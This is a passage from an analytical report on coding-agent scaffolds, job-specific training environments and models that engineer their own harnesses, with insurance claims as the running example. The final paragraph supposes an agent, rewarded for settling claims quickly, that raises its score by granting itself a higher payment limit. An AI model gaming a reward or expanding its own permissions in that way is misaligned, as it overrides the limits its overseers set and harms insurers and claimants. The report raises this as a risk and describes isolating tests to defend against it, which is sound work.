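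Scaffolds have a much larger effect on cost. Liu and Han found that with GLM-5.3-Flash, a solved task cost about three times as much in Claude Code as in OpenCode. Claude Code sends 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions with every step, compared with 800 for mini-SWE-agent. But a scaffold that sends more tokens per step isn't always more expensive, because the model may finish in fewer steps. With Claude Opus 5.5, the three scaffolds cost nearly the same.

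Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, report a far larger gap, with OpenCode using about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as the scaffold Goose. That figure is doubtful. With one model, Goose used 28,142 tokens per solved task and solved 48% of tasks in an average of 18 turns, or only about 750 tokens per turn. A scaffold that resends the conversation at every turn would use far more, so Goose's count probably omits most of the resent text. Vats and Golev mention differences in counting as one possible cause of the gap. Their quality result, a difference of 0 to 8 points, is closer to Liu and Han's.

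Scaffolds matter more when the model lacks something it needs. *Same Model, Different Harness* (2026) describes software that shortens old results when the context window fills up. This software brought large gains when the window was small and made little difference when there was plenty of room. The leading models on ARC-AGI-3 also gained most from software that preserved their earlier reasoning.

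*Better Harnesses, Smaller Models* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) provides the best example for routine office work. One of its tasks, which is similar to processing claims, is to handle a company's equipment requests, keep each department within its budget and reply to the managers. In a general scaffold, a leading Gemini model scored 97.3% and a small open model scored 75.0%. With a scaffold built for the task, the small model scored 98.3% at about 8% of the larger model's cost. The new scaffold gave it a fixed plan and fewer tools, and blocked it from sending the same message to the same person twice.

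Yang and colleagues tried this on seven business tasks with three small models. Tailored scaffolds significantly improved results in 16 of the 21 task-model combinations, and in seven the small model caught up with the large one. The method worked best when every case followed a similar procedure. It might work well for straightforward water-damage claims, but probably not for disputed claims, where each file raises different questions. More capable small models gained much more than weaker ones, so a scaffold can't fully make up for missing ability.

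### Pokémon with different kinds of help

In 2025, public attempts at Pokémon showed how hard it is to separate a model's contribution from its scaffold's. Anthropic streamed Claude 3.7 Sonnet playing Pokémon Red. Claude had screenshots, some information from the game's memory, a notebook and a tool for walking to a chosen spot, and it spent days in a single cave. An independent developer, Joel Zhang, gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a text map of the places it had explored, along with helper agents for finding routes and solving boulder puzzles. Gemini finished Pokémon Blue that May after about 800 hours.

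Zhang warned viewers against comparing how well Gemini and the other model played, because the two had different tools and received different information. Zhang had also changed the scaffold during Gemini's run. In a second run, with the scaffold fixed from the start, Gemini needed about half the time. The model was almost the same, so much of the improvement presumably came from the finished scaffold, though the difference between two runs could also be luck.

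*Orak* (2025) gives a more controlled comparison on Pokémon Red. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 83.3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 63.9 and GPT-4o 38.9. Adding pictures to the text description raised GPT-4o's score to 41.7, an increase that could be due to chance, and did not change Gemini's. A small Llama model scored zero with every scaffold, including those that had it plan ahead or reflect on its mistakes. These models are old, but the results fit Yang and colleagues' finding that a scaffold helps a model that can already do part of the job.

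### Narrow agents against one with every tool

An insurer could give one agent every tool or divide the work among several narrow agents. *Economy of Minds* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2026) makes the two kinds of agent compete. All the agents use the same language model weights and differ only in their prompts. Each has a fixed bid and a balance of imaginary money. At every step, the highest bidder among the agents whose conditions fit the situation takes the next action and pays its bid to the agent that acted before it. Success brings a reward. Agents that run out of money disappear, and rich ones produce slightly altered copies of themselves.

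Qi and colleagues tested a group of agents on questions about company finances. Most agents had one tool each, such as a search of official filings or of the web. The researchers then added a generalist with all the tools. The number of generalist agents rose briefly, then fell back to one, while the two search specialists grew to between five and eight agents each. The researchers suggest that the generalist's prompt had accumulated broad advice, whereas the specialists' prompts contained more precise rules about when to act.

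However, the result is about the number of agents, and more agents don't necessarily give better answers. The evidence on accuracy is mixed. The group of narrow agents averaged 52.5% on the finance questions, compared with 45.0% for a single agent with all the tools. On mathematics problems, the group averaged 43.9%, below the single agent's 51.9%. The paper's headline figure of 57.0% comes from the group's best run. Narrow prompts can evidently help with work that divides naturally by tool, as claims processing partly does. But every agent ran on the same general model, so these results support specialised instructions and provide little evidence about specialised weights.

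### What developers spend on training for particular jobs

AI developers also pay for job-specific training, mainly by buying training environments from outside companies. Coding and mathematics came first, and office work is now a growing share. WOWO's *AI Companies Are Creating Fictional Workplaces*, which summarises a report in The Atlantic, describes an environment built around an invented pillow manufacturer, with financial records, emails, performance reviews and office gossip. Another environment reproduces a lawsuit against a care home, with more than 100 fictional documents. Some material comes from real companies. Jacobs's *Slack chats and internal data from failed startups* reports that a firm that winds up start-ups has arranged nearly 100 sales of their internal data, for $10,000 to $100,000 per company.

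Total spending is uncertain. Barber and Denain cite a news report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments in the year from September 2025. Wing VC's *RL Environments for Agentic AI*, an investor's analysis, puts Anthropic's actual spending at tens of millions of dollars a year, with growth of three to five times likely in 2026. If Anthropic started at $50 million, that growth would bring its spending to between $150 million and $250 million. Other customers also spend heavily. ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier* estimates that American companies sell about half a billion dollars' worth of training data to Chinese developers, including some environments. Halluminate, a nine-person company that works only on finance, has annual revenue in the tens of millions of dollars, according to Shao.

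Computing still costs far more than environments. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* calculates that Anthropic spent at least $5.93 billion on computing for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026. At that rate, even the full $1 billion for environments would be about a twelfth of yearly spending on computing.

### Weak generalisation or a shared cost?

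The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in late 2025 that this spending counts against the idea that models learn in a general way. New office workers don't need to practice on a copy of every program they will use. If models would soon learn on the job as people do, developers would have little reason to teach them to use spreadsheets and web browsers in advance.

The usual reply is that a developer pays for the training once and every user benefits, because a model's weights can be copied, whereas each human worker has to learn spreadsheets separately. If a set of claims-processing tasks costs $2.2 million, including computing, and 1,000 insurers use the resulting model, the cost is $2,200 per insurer. Patel accepted that teaching models common tools this way is efficient, but thought that people underestimate how much of a job depends on company-specific knowledge.

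Evidence from the market partly supports each side. ChinaTalk reports that selling an environment to another customer costs almost nothing, so its cost can be spread across developers as well as users. But developers keep buying new environments. Jerry Wu, Halluminate's chief executive, told Shao that the company's environments have to double in complexity every six to eight months to stay useful, which would be an increase of eight to 16 times over two years. Old environments become less useful because models have learned to pass them, so developers are mostly paying to reach harder work, and only partly to maintain what models could already do.

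The need for so many separate subjects is better evidence that transfer is limited. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees said that mathematics tasks are easy to make but don't carry over well to other abilities, which is consistent with the experiments on logic puzzles and tables. A model that generalised fully from coding would not need to train on environments that simulate invented pillow companies. Still, a developer might buy such environments even if transfer were quite good, because a few extra points of reliability in finance or law could be worth many millions of dollars. Researchers could test transfer directly by training one model on environments from every industry except insurance and another on environments from all industries, then comparing the two on claims from an insurer that was in neither model's training data.

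In the break-even rule, environments move part of the cost from c, the cost of adding a task, to C0, the cost of the general system. They can't move all of it, because no developer can train a model in advance on one insurer's unwritten exceptions or connect it to that insurer's database. If that work cost each insurer $200,000, its $2,200 share of the training would be about 1% of the total.

### Models that do the engineering themselves

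The remaining work would be much cheaper if models could do it, and they already do a lot of closely related work at AI companies. Anthropic stated in the filing for its stock-market listing that Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026, according to Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026). Engineers increasingly direct and review the work. Claude also helps generate training data and run automated evaluations, which are two of the main parts of adapting a model.

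The filing also puts the daily amount of code per engineer in the third quarter at more than 45 times the 2024 level. The second-quarter figure was eight times the 2024 level, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic advierte que Claude avanza hacia desarrollarse a sí misma*. Useful work is unlikely to have risen more than fivefold in one quarter. Agents can easily produce long programs, and the filing doesn't define a contribution, which might be a line or a whole set of changes.

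Anthropic rates Claude's autonomy on the company's AI research and development tasks from 0 (no AI) to 5 (fully independent). Claude reached level 4 on 26% of these tasks in August, up from less than 1% in February, according to iProfesional's *Claude ya realiza el 26% de las tareas de Anthropic*. At level 4, Claude does most of the work from a general instruction, under human supervision. People do more of the work on the other 74%. Anthropic's staff are expert users with modern software, so an insurer couldn't expect the same share.

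More direct evidence comes from agents that build or improve scaffolds. Yang and colleagues used an agent to produce their 21 tailored scaffolds. It repeatedly ran the small model on training cases, read the records of the model's failures, edited the scaffold's code and tested the result. *Meta-Harness* (2026) uses a similar loop and keeps the code, scores and records of all earlier versions in files, so that the agent can look up why an attempt failed. According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), the scaffolds it found for mathematics also helped five models not used in the search, by an average of 4.7 points. Some of this engineering can therefore be reused with a different model.

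Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues (2026), in *HarnessOpt-Bench*, compared how well five general models do this job. Each model received a simple working scaffold for another agent and could edit any of its code. It had a limited number of test runs, because testing an agent is slow and expensive. The researchers then tested its final version on tasks it had never seen. They used a normalised score, with the original scaffold's result as 0 and a perfect result as 1, so an improvement from 40% to 70% is a gain of 0.5. With all five models working through the same coding software, the average gains were:

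| Model improving the scaffold | OfficeQA (questions about documents) | BrowseComp-Plus (research in a fixed collection) | Terminal-Bench (command-line work) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.63 | 0.48 | 0.29 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.51 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.41 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.29 | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.04 |

Differences smaller than about 0.05 or 0.06 could be noise, so the weakest model achieved almost nothing on two of the tasks. Claude Opus 5 greatly improved all three scaffolds. But the starting scaffolds were deliberately plain and no better than the weakest public ones, so part of the gain may have come from adding well-known techniques. That would still be valuable to an insurer without specialist engineers. Models released since the test would probably do better.

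In a separate test, the models started with a scaffold that didn't work at all and had to build an agent for GAIA's general-assistant tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's own coding software, scored highest, at 49%. Claude Opus 5 scored 47%.

Automatic tuning can also give misleading results, because an agent that tries many versions may find one that merely suits the test cases. *SoL-Pi* (2026) warns that gains look too large when the search and the final test share tasks. *StarHarness* (2026) describes a stricter method for business software that uses three sets of tasks. The agent sees the first set, results on a hidden second set determine which changes to keep, and the third set is used for the final score. An insurer using this method would need enough checked claims for all three sets.

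People still have to supply those claims, decide what the right outcome was, and set the permissions. If an agent rewarded for settling claims quickly could set its own permissions, it could raise its score by giving itself a higher payment limit. Ursekar and colleagues enforced a similar boundary by running every test on a separate server, where the model could change the scaffold but not the tasks, the scoring or its own budget.
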